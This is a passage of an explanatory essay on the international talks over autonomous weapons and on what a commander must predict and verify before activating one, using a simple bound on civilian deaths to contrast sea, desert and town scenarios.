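Seventy-six states supported negotiating a binding treaty by September, according to Human Rights Watch, and 70 of them were voting members of the weapons convention under which the talks take place. Those 70 are a majority of the voting members, but the convention makes decisions by consensus. Russia saw no need for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control.

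At the convention's Review Conference in November, the members agreed as a compromise to "develop" an instrument, because some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relays the Swiss broadcaster RTS. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Anews reports that the expert group's two-year mandate includes recommending the instrument's legal status, which could be that of a binding protocol. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

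Until those talks produce new rules, a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must follow the existing law of armed conflict and any rules the commander's own state adds.

### What the commander still has to predict

Placing the judgement with the commander settles who is accountable for it, but the software still has to be verified because the commander's judgement includes a prediction of what the weapon will do. If the commander wrongly believes that the weapon detects occupied houses, the limit of 2 deaths won't have the effect the commander intended.

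How much the commander has to predict depends on the limits. Let *m* be the largest number of civilians that any single attack within the permitted area could kill, and *n* the maximum number of attacks. Whatever the software forecasts, the mission can kill at most

*m* × *n*

civilians. On an empty stretch of sea, *m* is zero and the total is zero. If a desert sector never has more than 2 civilians within reach of one warhead, no attack there can exceed a limit of 2, even if the weapon mistakes a truck for a launcher. The commander has to trust the boundary, the counter and the information about who is in the sector, but not the learned forecast. Engineers can write the boundary and the counter as ordinary rules and test them as such, though they also have to check what happens when an enemy jams the weapon's navigation.

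In the town, at least 9 people were within reach of a single attack. No boundary that includes the house brings *m* down to 2, so the commander could authorise attacks there only by trusting the software to recognise when the house was full. That trust has to come from tests carried out before the war, despite their limits. The argument from human judgement therefore solves the verification problem at sea and in the desert, but not in the town. There, a reviewer would have to assess the commander's reasons for believing the weapon's forecast, which still requires evidence about the forecast itself.

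The commander may also know very little about those tests. On the second-to-last day, the chair changed the draft from requiring that people understand the weapon to requiring only that they be able to, because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. A commander who receives a one-page certificate and activates the weapon is much like the officer who approves a recommendation after 20 seconds, since neither has had a real opportunity to check the system they rely on.

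A strict rule would make that ignorance a reason not to use the weapon. The December 2025 draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Under such a rule, a commander who could not explain why the forecast should be trusted in a town full of displaced families would have to move the boundary, have an officer examine each target, or not use the weapon.
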